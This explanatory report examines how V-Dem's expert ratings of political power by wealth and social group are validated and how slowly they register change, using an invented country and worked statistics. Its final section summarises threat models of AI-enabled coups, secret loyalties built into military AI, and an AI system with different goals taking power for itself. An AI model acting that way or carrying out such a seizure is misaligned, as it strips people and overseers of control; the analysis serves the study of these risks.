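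A disagreement between the two datasets could therefore come from their different definitions rather than an error in either. The most informative comparison would use countries where the main social groups are ethnic and where one of them gained or lost its place in government in a known year. Both measures should move in the same direction at about the same time. Agreement would not be fully independent evidence, because people's judgments shape both datasets, though a minister's ethnicity is easier to check than his influence. The v16 methodology reports no comparison of this kind.

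### Whether policy follows the rich

Political scientists also study the power of the rich without expert ratings, by comparing what people with different incomes say they want in surveys with what the government does. In his 2012 book on the United States, Martin Gilens found that policy usually matched the preferences of the most affluent, while the great majority had little or no effect on it. *Poor and Powerless* summarizes that work and a 2013 study of 24 democracies by Rosset and colleagues, which found that greater economic inequality went with worse political representation of people on low incomes.

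Studies like these are closer to the wealth indicator than Polity is, but they are hard to interpret because people with high and average incomes often want the same things. Suppose a survey in Kelmark covers 100 proposals, and the two groups agree on 80 of them. The government does what they want on all 80. On the other 20, the rich prevail 12 times and people of average income 8 times. The rich therefore get their way on 92 of the 100 proposals and average earners on 88, which looks nearly equal, even though the rich win 60 percent of the disputes. But a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, so even the 60 percent isn't strong evidence that the rich have more power.

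Matching preferences don't prove influence either. Ministers may cut a tax because rich people pressed for it, or because they always wanted to cut it anyway. A study of proposals under public discussion will also miss whatever the rich keep off the agenda. In Kelmark, a land tax never comes to a vote, so a list of votes would not show the families' most important success. V-Dem's experts are supposed to consider such cases, so their scores could be lower than a study of votes would imply and still be right.

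A direct test would correlate the wealth indicator with a measure of unequal responsiveness. With 24 democracies and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.75. The two measures would probably be related, but how closely would remain unclear. The result also would not apply to autocracies, where honest surveys and meaningful votes are rare.

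Agreement in a single country is even harder to interpret. Many of the experts who rate the United States presumably know Gilens's work. If they rate the country low because of it, his findings can't serve as an independent check on their ratings.

### Income inequality as a test

Researchers can also validate a measure by checking whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. *Poor and Powerless* comes closest to doing this for the wealth indicator, although the sociologist Wade Cole was studying the effects of inequality and assumed the indicator was valid. He used 2,640 yearly observations from 136 countries, an average of about 19 years per country. He measured income inequality after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and rises toward 100 as income becomes concentrated among fewer people.

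Cole rescaled the wealth indicator to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readers can use his list of country averages as a simple check on whether the scores look plausible.

| Rank | Country | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweden | 1.91 |
| 3 | Netherlands | 1.74 |
| 8 | Niger | 1.54 |
| 10 | Burundi | 1.48 |
| 12 | Canada | 1.18 |
| 59 | United States | 0.12 |
| 135 | Honduras | −2.14 |
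| 136 | Egypt | −2.16 |

Few specialists would be surprised to find Sweden at the top, or the United States well below Canada. The high ratings for Niger and Burundi are harder to explain. Soldiers may have held power there instead of wealthy people, in which case a high rating is correct even though ordinary citizens had little say. Or the experts who rated these countries may have been generous, and the model may have had too few links to other countries to correct for it. The list comes from V-Dem data released in 2017, and later changes to the model could have moved both countries.

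In Cole's preferred regression, a Gini coefficient 10 points higher is associated with a wealth indicator 0.23 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for national income, Polity's democracy score, workers' rights, left-wing government and several other factors. Because political power might also affect inequality, Cole ran a second regression using only the variation in inequality predicted by infant mortality and the population shares of young and old people. This doubled the estimate to 0.46. A statistical test gave no clear sign of reverse causation (p = 0.14), so he prefers the smaller, more precise estimate.

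Apart from any statistical problems, this result does little to validate the wealth indicator, because either result would have agreed with a credible theory. One group of theories predicts that the rich gain power as inequality grows because money buys influence. Another predicts that the poor gain power, because they organize to demand redistribution or because elites make concessions to avoid a revolution. Cole treats the two groups as rivals and finds support for the first.

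### The circularity objection

The result could also be circular if experts infer the power of the rich from visible inequality, despite V-Dem's instruction to keep the two apart. An expert who knows little about who drafted the tax laws might see gated suburbs and slums, conclude that the rich must run the country, and choose a 1. If enough experts do this, the wealth indicator will follow income inequality even where inequality and the political power of the rich are unrelated.

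A small bias would be enough to produce a difference of 0.23. If one standard deviation in Cole's data is about one unit on the latent scale, that difference changes the expected rating by roughly 0.2 of a category near the middle of the scale, using the thresholds from the Kelmark example. This would happen if one expert in five chose the next lower category in a country whose Gini coefficient is 10 points higher, and nobody would notice it from the individual ratings.

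Cole's second regression should reduce the problem of power affecting inequality, but it can't settle the objection that inequality affects the ratings. If a young population and high infant mortality predict greater inequality, and experts lower their ratings because they see that inequality, the regression will attribute the lower ratings to inequality, and its estimate of how inequality affects power will still be wrong. Experts may also react directly to the poverty behind high infant mortality.

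Several of Cole's other results bear on the objection:

- All eleven variables in his preferred regression explain 42.5 percent of the variation in the wealth indicator, and leaving out income inequality lowers this to 39.2 percent. Experts are clearly not just copying inequality into their ratings, though a bias of the size described above would fit these figures.
- Inequality is also related to whether rich and poor people enjoy the same civil liberties, another V-Dem indicator. Here a Gini coefficient higher by 10 points goes with a score lower by 0.32 standard deviations, a larger figure than for political power. This is what one would expect if experts in unequal countries gave lower ratings on any question about rich and poor. But inequality could really harm both kinds of equality, for instance because going to court is expensive.
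- The relationship differs greatly between richer and poorer countries. A Gini coefficient higher by one standard deviation (10.2 points) goes with a wealth indicator lower by about 1.0 in the richest quarter of countries, 0.3 in the poorest quarter and 0.1 in the rest, where it is not statistically significant.

If experts everywhere inferred power from inequality in the same way, the relationship between inequality and their scores should be similar everywhere, so the large differences count against that simple version of the objection. However, experts in rich countries may be more aware of inequality, because governments there publish better figures and the subject gets more attention. Or money may really buy more influence there, because campaigns and lobbying are more expensive. Cole's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

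Countries where income equality and political equality don't match would provide a better test. Cole cites the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who point to countries in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa with fairly equal incomes but severe political inequality, and to Mauritius, with great income inequality but relative political equality. If V-Dem's experts gave the first group low ratings and Mauritius a high one, they would be rating something other than income. But the income data need checking first, because the lowest Gini coefficient in Cole's sample, 15.4, is for Mauritius in 2002, which is hard to reconcile with great income inequality there.

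V-Dem could also test the objection by randomly giving each expert one of two versions of an anchoring vignette. Both would describe the same elections, donations and tax votes, but the richest tenth of the population would own 40 percent of all wealth in one version and 70 percent in the other. Since the political facts are the same, the average ratings should be too, and any difference would show how much experts infer about political power from wealth alone.

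The experiment would need about 250 experts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 of a category, assuming that ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.8. V-Dem gave vignettes to 1,400 experts in its 2016–2017 update, so a sample of 500 seems realistic if enough of them know the subject. Until someone runs such a test, users of the wealth indicator should be careful with any result that relates it to income or wealth inequality. The objection matters less for studies that compare the indicator with, say, election rules.

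### Tests for each indicator

The evidence for the two indicators is similar in some respects and quite different in others.

| Kind of evidence | Wealth indicator | Group indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the question | V-Dem's reviews and pilot | V-Dem's reviews and pilot |
| How experts understood the question | None in V-Dem's methodology | None in V-Dem's methodology |
| What predicts expert reliability | Results for six other indicators only | Results for six other indicators only |
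| Relation to similar indicators | Correlations of about 0.5, mostly from the same experts | Correlations of about 0.5, mostly from the same experts |
| Closest outside measure | Studies of whose preferences policy follows, mainly in democracies | Ethnic Power Relations, for ethnic groups and executive power |
| Relation to a suspected cause | Income inequality in 136 countries, with circularity unresolved | Not part of Cole's study |

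The group indicator would be easier to validate further, because the exclusion of a social group often leaves public evidence. Researchers could use V-Dem's own factual indicator on legal bars to office to check whether countries that ban an ethnic or religious group from office score lower than those that don't. They could also check the scores against dated events. For example, South Africa's score should rise sharply around 1994, when its first election open to all races ended white minority rule.

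The abolition of property requirements for voting could play the same role for the wealth indicator, and many countries' archives record when it happened. But those reforms mostly date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and they changed who could vote. An indicator could register them correctly and still miss a modern shift in who influences decisions. To test for that, researchers would need cases where court records, a parliamentary inquiry or similar evidence later revealed how much influence wealthy people had. They could then compare that evidence with the experts' earlier ratings. Because V-Dem lets experts revise their ratings, researchers would have to use the release from before the evidence came out.

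## How large a change must be before the scores show it

An indicator can rank countries correctly and still miss a recent change within one of them. A shift of power can lower Kelmark's published score only if enough experts notice it and think it large enough to warrant a different category, and only after V-Dem publishes a new release.

### A slow shift in Kelmark

Kelmark starts with a latent score of 0.2 on the wealth indicator, and all five of its experts give it a 2. Every year, the rich families gain a little more control over schools and local roads, which they used to leave to others. At first they influence which schools get new buildings, and later who becomes a head teacher. The latent score falls by 0.1 a year and reaches −0.8 after ten years.

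An expert keeps answering 2 until their perception drops below the threshold between 2 and 1. This example assumes that category 2 is one unit wide on the latent scale, that each expert's first perception is equally likely to lie anywhere within it, and that every expert perceives each year's full fall. After a total fall of d, each expert has changed category with probability d. The chance that none of the five experts has changed is (1 − d)⁵, and the chance that all of them have is d⁵.

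| Years | Fall in latent score | No expert has changed | Average number who have | All five have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 59% | 0.5 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 33% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.8 | under 0.1% | 4 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0% | 5 | 100% |

After the first year, the most likely result is that no expert has changed a rating. In that case, V-Dem merges that year with the ones before it and gives them all the same score. After two years, there is still a one in three chance that no rating has changed.

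The assumptions favor early detection, because real experts don't notice every small change. Someone who studies parliament may never hear how the families choose head teachers. An expert who does hear of it may wait a few years to see whether it lasts, or may just repeat last year's rating.

### How many experts have to change category

The formulas for combining experts' perceptions show how far the score falls once some of them have moved. Take five experts with a reliability of 1 and equal confidence, let the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 across all countries and years, and let one category correspond to one unit of perception. If k experts move down one category, the sum of the perceptions falls by k. The starting value is an average of the five ratings, so it falls by k/5. The sum and the starting value together have a weight of 6, and the score falls by

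> (k + k/5) / 6 = 0.2k

The standard deviation is √(1/6), or about 0.41, however many experts move.

| Experts who move from 2 to 1 | Score | 68 percent interval | Probability of a real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.61 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.41 to 0.41 | 64% |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.61 to 0.21 | 76% |
| 3 | −0.40 | −0.81 to 0.01 | 85% |
| 4 | −0.60 | −1.01 to −0.19 | 92% |
| 5 | −0.80 | −1.21 to −0.39 | 96% |

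Pemstein and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that it is reasonable to be confident a change occurred between two years if their 68 percent intervals don't overlap. The intervals separate once the scores differ by more than twice 0.41, or 0.82. If four experts lower their ratings, the score falls by 0.80, which is just too little, so all five have to lower them. In the slow shift described above, it becomes more likely than not that all five have done so only in the ninth year.

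The last column of the table gives the probability that the latent score is lower than before, treating the errors in the two years as independent. When the two intervals only just separate, that probability is about 92 percent. Researchers who want the more usual 95 percent confidence in a two-sided test would need a difference of 1.13, which is more than the scores change even when every expert moves their rating by one category.

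This calculation assumes the experts' perceptions are known, so it understates the uncertainty. V-Dem has only the categories the experts choose, and a 2 could come from a perception anywhere between two thresholds. With the thresholds from the Kelmark example, using categories loses about a tenth of the information and raises the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.42. The model must also estimate every expert's thresholds and reliability, which widens the intervals further.

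A mistake about an expert's thresholds affects the years before and after a change in much the same way, so part of it cancels out when researchers compare the scores. For this reason, Pemstein and colleagues consider it best practice to work with the simulated scores themselves. A researcher subtracts the earlier year's score from the later year's in each simulation and counts how often the result is negative. If it is negative in 1,620 of 1,800 simulations, the model's estimated probability of a fall is 90 percent, even if the published intervals overlap.

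Other combinations of experts change the requirement considerably:

- **A move of two categories.** Each expert who moves lowers the score by 0.4, so three of the five are enough.
- **Only three experts.** A unanimous move of one category lowers the score by 1.0, but each interval now extends 0.5 on either side, so the two intervals still touch.
- **Five experts with a reliability of 0.5.** With the corrected weights (β² instead of β), each interval extends 0.67 on either side. The scores would have to differ by 1.33, more than a unanimous move of one category can produce.

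Whether a researcher detects a change also depends on which years they compare. In the slow shift, one expert changes category every two years on average, so the score falls by about 0.1 a year. A researcher who compares each year only with the one before will probably miss the change. Comparing the latest year with one a decade earlier is much more likely to reveal it, though this can show only that power shifted at some point in those ten years.

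### When the scores come out

V-Dem publishes its scores once a year, usually in March, and Our World in Data's *Equality of political power across social groups* lists March 2027 for its next update. If power shifts in January 2026, the first scores that can reflect it will come out about fourteen months later. If it shifts in December 2026, they will come out about three months later, but the experts will have had only a few weeks to judge it.

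V-Dem weights the yearly score by the number of days, which can also dilute a change that comes late in a year. If all five experts report that Kelmark fell from a 2 to a 1 on October 1, 2025, the lower score applies to 92 days, a quarter of the year, so the 2025 score falls by 0.25 instead of 1.0. The full drop first appears in the 2026 score, published in March 2027, seventeen months after the event. V-Dem's separate file of daily scores would show it a year earlier.

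Pemstein and colleagues note that many experts enter one rating for the whole year. These experts must decide whether three months of greater control by the rich are enough to lower the 2025 rating from 2 to 1. If they leave it at 2, even the daily file shows no change until 2026.

The delays used to be longer. According to Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem updated 54 countries in its March 2015 release and 76 in its March 2016 release. It first updated all countries in April 2017, so some countries' first ratings for 2013 appeared more than three years after that year ended.

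### Moves that mean nothing

When only one of the five experts in Kelmark lowers a rating, readers can't tell from the score whether a real shift is beginning or the expert was careless, changed their mind, or had been persuaded by something they read.

A lower rating from one expert is weaker evidence of a real change if experts often change ratings for no good reason. Suppose each of 182 countries has five experts, and each expert has a 5 percent chance per year of lowering a rating without good reason. Suppose also that the wealthy really gain power in ten of these countries, and that the latent score there falls by 0.2. In about seven of those ten, the fall itself will lead at least one expert to lower the rating. At least one expert will also lower the rating in about 39 of the other 172 countries, so most countries with a lowered rating will have had no real change.

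A stricter rule, which requires two experts to change their ratings, leaves about four false alarms but catches only about three of the ten real changes. The 5 percent rate is a guess, but researchers could estimate the true rate from the individual ratings that V-Dem publishes, for example by counting how often one expert lowers a rating and then raises it again while the others leave theirs unchanged.

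Turnover among experts also produces false signals. In its cautionary notes to v14, V-Dem warns that estimates sometimes change significantly where it has too few experts, most likely because of which experts left and not because anything changed in the country. It strongly advises against using the estimate for any year with three or fewer ratings. Each expert-coded variable has a companion with the suffix _nr that gives the number of ratings, so users can filter these years out.

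Because of the merging rule, an expert's departure may affect the score years later. Suppose two of Kelmark's experts give it a 3 and three give it a 2, for an average of 2.4. The two who gave it a 3 leave after rating 2018. As long as none of the others changes a rating, the years from 2019 on belong to the same stretch, and the departed experts' 3s still count. In 2022 one of the remaining three moves from 2 to 1. This starts a new stretch, which the departed experts never rated, and the average drops to 1.67.

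The score then falls by about 0.73, although only one person has changed a rating. It would have fallen by 0.2 if all five had stayed. The model can remove part of the difference if ratings from earlier decades show that the two who left were less strict. The intervals would still overlap, but anyone who plotted only the central estimates would see what looks like a large gain in power for Kelmark's wealthy in 2022.

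Replacing an expert is less harmful than losing one, but V-Dem only partly corrects for differences in experts' standards. If a newcomer is half a category stricter than their predecessor, the score of a country with five experts falls by about 0.1. V-Dem's adjustment for experts who joined before v10 applies only to the starting value, which has a sixth of the total weight, so it offsets less than 0.02 of that drop. How much of the rest is corrected depends on how well the model estimates the newcomer's thresholds.

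V-Dem also mentions small jumps caused by the simulation itself, but these matter much less. With 1,800 independent simulated scores and a standard deviation of 0.41, the median would typically be off by about 0.01, a twentieth of the effect of one expert moving one category. For some indicators, the simulations don't settle on a stable score. The v14 notes list about thirty such variables, including the indicator for power by urban or rural location but not the wealth or group indicator.

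A researcher can separate the effect of expert turnover from real change by comparing only the ratings of experts who rated both years. If Kelmark's score falls between 2018 and 2022 but no expert who rated both years lowered their rating, the fall comes from a change in who did the rating.

### Pessimism that experts share

A harder problem arises if the same experts stay but become more pessimistic. Reports of democratic decline have been common in recent years, and an expert who reads them may give a country a 2 where he or she would once have given it a 3, even though nothing there has changed. Because the model assumes constant thresholds, it would treat the lower ratings as a real fall.

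Political scientists disagree about how much of the recent decline in measured democracy comes from pessimism of this kind. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised the possibility, and Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt and colleagues, some of them on V-Dem's team, replied in 2024. Pemstein and colleagues cite that reply for its discussion of how directly observable indicators differ from expert-rated ones, a difference central to the dispute. Coppedge and colleagues cite an analysis by Tetteh and Edgell (2024) on whether experts' errors vary over time.

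Observable facts, such as whether a ruling party lost an election, don't depend on anyone's mood. If they stay the same while experts' ratings fall, the experts may have become too pessimistic. But a government can also weaken democracy in ways these facts don't capture, for example by letting its friends buy the main television stations before it wins an honestly counted election. The experts would then be right to lower their ratings. A gap between the two kinds of measure is therefore consistent with both explanations.

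The disagreement matters most for averages over many countries, because averaging reduces errors that differ from country to country but not errors that countries share. Suppose one expert in five in every country lowers a rating by one category out of pessimism. Each country's score falls by 0.2, too little to separate the earlier and later uncertainty intervals in any country. The average over 182 countries also falls by 0.2, but the standard error of that change would be only about 0.04 if errors in different countries were independent, so the decline would look almost certain.

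The wealth indicator is more exposed to this problem than most. Researchers who suspect that experts rate elections too pessimistically can check the ratings against who won and who lost, but they have no comparable count of how often wealthy people get their way. Writing about the power of billionaires has also become common. Experts who read it may give lower ratings because they have learned something true about their country, in which case the lower ratings are correct, or because they have adopted a harsher standard.

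V-Dem could use its anchoring vignettes, which it has included in every round since 2016, to check whether experts' standards have become harsher. If 500 experts rated the same vignette in 2016 and again ten years later, and their individual changes had a standard deviation of one category, an average shift of 0.2 categories would be over four times its standard error. Few experts will have rated the same vignette twice by chance, so V-Dem would have to arrange for them to do so. The test would also miss some pessimism, because an expert who has lost hope for Kelmark may still rate an unnamed, imaginary country as before.

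Newcomers' ratings provide another test for pessimism. An expert who joined in 2024 rated 2010 in hindsight that year, while first-wave experts originally rated it in 2012 or 2013. If experts have generally become gloomier, newcomers should rate 2010 lower than the first wave did at the time. If the two groups agree about 2010 and both rate 2024 lower, a general change in standards is a less likely explanation for the decline. Newcomers might be stricter for other reasons, so the comparison would need ratings from experts who joined in several years.

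Recent events are also hard to code, and Nils Weidmann has studied how experts do it. Someone who rates 2025 early in 2026 doesn't know how things will turn out. If a billionaire is appointed finance minister, experts may see the start of permanent control and lower the score too early, and the minister may resign after six months. Or they may treat the appointment as an ordinary one and realize only years later that it changed who writes the tax laws, so the score falls too late. Experts can correct either mistake in a later update.

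### South Africa, Russia and the United States

The first wave of experts rated the years up to 2012 in hindsight, knowing how each episode had ended. Shifts of power before 2012 can therefore show whether the categories and the model register a change of a given size, but only later shifts can test whether experts notice a change in time. The calculations below apply the same simplified formula as before to the ratings that the answer categories would suggest for each country, so the results are not V-Dem's published scores.

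South Africa is an easy case for the group indicator. Under apartheid, the white minority held political power. Under the category wording, an expert would choose a 0 if white South Africans count as one group, or a 1 if Afrikaans and English speakers count as two. After the election of April 27, 1994, the first open to all races, every major group had some power, which fits a 3.

If all five experts moved from 0 to 3, the score would rise by 3.0, almost four times the change needed for the intervals to separate. If only two did, it would rise by 1.2, which is also enough. If the experts entered the date of the election, the new score would apply to 249 days of 1994, so about 68 percent of the increase would appear in that year's score and the rest in 1995.

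An earlier South African reform would be much harder to see in the scores. The 1983 constitution gave Coloured and Indian South Africans their own chambers of parliament, but the white chamber kept control and the Black majority remained excluded. An expert who thought the new chambers had real power could move from 0 to 1. One who considered them a façade would stay at 0, and one who had already chosen 1 because of the two white language groups would have no reason to move. If two of five experts moved, the score would rise by 0.4, and the intervals before and after the reform would overlap.

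In Russia, the wealthy gained political power quickly during the 1990s. In 1995 the government let a few bankers acquire large state companies cheaply in exchange for loans. In 1996 leading businessmen helped finance President Boris Yeltsin's reelection, and one of them, Vladimir Potanin, then became a deputy prime minister. Many experts might give Russia a 1 on the wealth indicator by 1996, because the wealthy had a dominant hold on power and people of average income had little say.

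The size of the change in the score depends on how the experts rate the Soviet period. Some might choose a 4 and others a 1, as with any one-party state where neither the rich nor the poor have a say. If three experts start at 4 and two at 1, and all five end at 1, the average falls from 2.8 to 1.0 and the change is clear. If only one starts at 4, the average falls from 1.6 to 1.0 and the intervals overlap. The indicator might therefore not show the change even if all five experts agree about what happened in the 1990s.

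Experts may also date the change differently. If all five lower their rating from 4 to 1, but one does so in 1992, two in 1995 and two in 1996, the score falls by 0.6, then by 1.2 and then by another 1.2. Because the experts disagree about the date, the chart would show a gradual decline over four years, although each of them reported a single abrupt break.

Of the three cases, only the United States can be used to test whether the scores detect a change promptly, and only for part of the period from 2010 to 2025. In January 2010, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations and unions could spend unlimited amounts on campaigning that was independent of the candidates. Experts in the first wave rated 2010 two or three years later, after the 2012 election had shown how donors were using the ruling. From 2013 on, experts rated events in regular updates, though until 2017 these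 could be years late.

In Cole's data, the United States was close to the average of the countries he studied between 1981 and 2011. Suppose that in 2009 three of its five experts gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. The three could accept that unlimited spending made the wealthy more powerful and still keep their score, because a 2 already means that other people have influence only over matters that wealthy people care less about. It remains correct until those people have little say over anything. The other two could reasonably move from 3 to 2, which would lower the average score by 0.4. The intervals before and after the change would still overlap, even though every expert had responded sensibly to a real increase in the power of donors.

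New research can also change the scores for old years. Martin Gilens's 2012 book on the influence of affluent Americans covers policy decisions made well before 2010. An expert convinced by it might lower the ratings for the 1980s and 1990s as well as recent years. The whole line would shift down, with no step in 2010, making it look as if the wealthy had gained nothing from *Citizens United* because they were already so powerful.

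Events in 2024 and 2025 are a better test of how quickly experts react. Elon Musk, the world's richest person, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then, for several months of 2025, led a government effort to cut spending. The March 2025 release was the first that could reflect his donations, and the March 2026 release was the first that could reflect his role in government. Experts might still disagree about whether one man's influence, some of it temporary, changed the power of wealthy people as a group.

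### Comparing one release with another

To find out how quickly experts noticed a change, researchers have to look at old releases, because the latest one may include ratings for earlier years that experts later lowered. Suppose the wealth indicator in v16 shows a clear fall in Kelmark in 2018. If the fall is already present in v9, which came out in April 2019 and was the first release to cover 2018, the experts noticed it at once. If it first appears in v13, from March 2023, they took four more years to notice it.

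A score for the same year can differ between releases for other reasons. V-Dem may have recruited new experts or collected new vignettes, which change its estimates of all the experts' thresholds. It has also changed the model. For instance, v16 has a new prior for the world average of each threshold, though Pemstein and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to countries' scores.

Researchers can avoid most of these complications by working with individual ratings instead of scores. Coppedge and colleagues say that V-Dem archives every expert's original ratings, including those of the few experts it has excluded. By comparing an expert's ratings across releases, a researcher could see when that expert first lowered the rating for 2018. If the researcher then ran the current model on the old ratings, any remaining difference from today's scores would have to come from ratings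 that experts have added or revised since.

The test would be most informative for changes whose timing is known from other evidence, such as a court ruling that abolished limits on donations. For each change, a researcher would count the releases until the first expert changed their score, until a majority had done so, and until the 68 percent intervals from before and after the change no longer overlapped. Doing this for twenty or thirty such changes since 2013 would give an estimate of the wealth indicator's actual delay, which the calculations for Kelmark can only approximate.

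## Whether the indicators could register power moving to those who control advanced AI

Some researchers expect advanced AI to change who has political power. Whether yearly scores for about 180 countries would show such a change depends on who gains power and who loses it. The wealth and group questions cover only some transfers of power, so an expert who follows the instructions perfectly may have no reason to change a rating when other transfers occur.

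### Why AI might shift political power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also without trying, because a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. The influence that comes from being needed may matter more than voting, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

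A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI systems did most of the work, revenue would come mainly from the companies that run them, and the government would have much less reason to do so. Governments also need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would make rulers less dependent on them. Human officials and judges also apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them.

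Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions this way even if nobody wants the result. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. People might stay prosperous while their influence over the economy and the state shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs.

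Power could also move much faster, and to identifiable people. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, any of whom can refuse. A head of government could replace these people with AI systems that obey only him or her. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems they sell to the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks better than anyone who might stop them.

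### Objections

The most familiar objection is that looms, washing machines and calculators took over particular tasks and people moved into other work, so AI may have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may also be able to do the other work. Their own figures support the objection so far, since labor's share of US national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. But its stability through earlier inventions can't show what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

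Governments, markets and public opinion can keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Even a well-meant remedy could backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. However, voters could demand both redistribution and tighter control over the government that pays it out.

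Much of the argument about taxes relies on the example of rentier states, which fund themselves with income such as oil revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI before losing the incentive to care about their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because many of their citizens live comfortably but have little political influence. Norway has earned huge sums from oil but remained democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. If existing institutions matter that much, AI revenue may be less dangerous in established democracies than elsewhere.

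*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before AI could replace most workers and soldiers, governments would still need people. A coup would need less time, since it requires only one period in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else.

A comment on LessWrong, an online forum where *AI-enabled coups* also appeared, questions whether people who used AI to seize power could keep that power. They would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily have other people supervise it, so an AI system with different goals could then take power for itself. If that is right, power might pass from the public to a small group and then to AI, and a measure that covered only one of these steps would miss the other.

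### Owners of AI companies turn wealth into policy

Suppose Kelmark, the invented country from earlier sections, has adopted public campaign funding. Its tenants and workers have won several fights over taxes, and experts rate it 3 on the wealth indicator. The owners of its two largest AI companies then begin to finance parties and hire former ministers. They win a law exempting data centers from the land tax despite opposition from unions and homeowners, who then also lose fights over banking and electricity prices. An expert should lower the rating to 2, because V-Dem's question covers political power gained through wealth, whether the wealth comes from AI, shipping or sugar.

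The wealth indicator fits less well when influence comes from what a company controls. Suppose Kelmark's tax office can't work without one company's AI model, and the finance minister gives way whenever the head of that company hints at ending the contract. An expert who goes by the answer categories would count his influence because he is rich, but one who goes by the clarification might not, because his power comes from the contract and not from his wealth. An engineer on an ordinary salary who decides what the model will refuse to do might have similar influence, but experts wouldn't count her as wealthy on either reading.

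Ownership can also make the company's influence harder to classify. If pension funds hold most of its shares, much of the profit goes to people of average income, who have no say in how the company lobbies. Most experts would probably still treat its influence as power held by the wealthy, because executives and large shareholders direct it.

### Workers lose bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can replace their members. V-Dem's six signs of political power include involvement in associations and influence over decisions. A weaker labor movement should therefore lower the wealth rating, if the expert can detect the change.

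Suppose a strike at Kelmark's main port used to cost its owners 10 million a day, and the government usually gave in on pensions within a week. After the port automates its cranes and scheduling, a strike costs 1 million a day. The union has as many members as before, its leaders still meet ministers, and dockworkers vote at the same rate. Its main threat is now much weaker, but outsiders may not realize this until the union calls a strike and loses. An expert who waits for that evidence could lower the rating years after the union lost its power.

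The question also covers only the gap between richer and poorer people. Many of the people AI could replace, such as lawyers and programmers, earn far more than average. If they lose influence to the owners of AI companies, some of the power moves within the group experts may consider wealthy.

Redistribution could even move the rating the wrong way. If Kelmark taxed its AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, the visible gap between rich and poor would narrow. An expert who judges power partly by that gap might raise the rating from 2 to 3, even though citizens would have less leverage over a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes. V-Dem tells experts to ignore economic inequality itself, but the evidence on whether they do is inconclusive.

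### Officials gain power through the AI they command

Because Coppedge and colleagues tell experts to disregard "positions of power within the state", the wealth question excludes much of what *AI-enabled coups* describes.

Suppose Kelmark's president replaces most of the police with AI surveillance and armed drones that obey only her. She ignores parliament, and the rich families lose their control over tax, land and banking. An expert could reason that the wealthy now have no more power than anyone else and raise the rating from 2 to 4. If all five experts did so, the score would rise by about 2.0 under the simplified formula from the previous section, and the chart would show a large gain in equality in the year of a coup.

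Real experts would probably disagree, as they might about a one-party state. Suppose two choose a 4 and the other three choose a 1. The two would raise the score by 0.8 and the three would lower it by 0.6, for a net rise of 0.2. The score would rise by the same amount if one expert raised a rating by one category.

V-Dem's other measures would be much more useful here. Its indices of judicial and legislative constraints on the executive should fall if a president ignores courts and parliament, and its electoral democracy index should fall if she cancels or rigs the next election. These indices would be less useful if she appeared to respect the courts and parliament, but judges never ruled against her and parliament passed whatever her AI systems drafted.

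### A foreign company gains influence

V-Dem's survey compares only "members of a polity" with one another. Suppose Kelmark's hospitals, courts and tax office all run on a foreign company's AI, and the government drops a privacy law when the company threatens to leave. The company's owners are wealthy but are not members of Kelmark's polity, and Kelmark's own rich families may have wanted the privacy law as much as everyone else. Since rich and poor in Kelmark have both lost influence, an expert could reasonably leave the rating at 2.

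The rating is more likely to fall if the company works through local people. If one of Kelmark's rich families has the exclusive right to sell the foreign system and uses it to control ministries, the expert can count that as power held by the country's own wealthy. V-Dem's scores could therefore differ between two countries that depend equally on the same company if only one has a local partner.

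The company's home country may not get a lower rating either. Experts there judge how power is distributed among their own citizens, so they have no reason to count a threat made against Kelmark's government. Koenig-Archibugi criticized this gap in the case of colonies. The gap could matter a great deal for AI if a few countries supply systems that most others can't do without.

### Decisions pass to AI systems

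Kulveit and colleagues describe a form of relative disempowerment in which elections continue and politicians still sign laws, but the politicians rely on AI to determine which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. V-Dem's coders could not record any power an AI system might hold, because the questions cover only members of the population and an AI system is not one.

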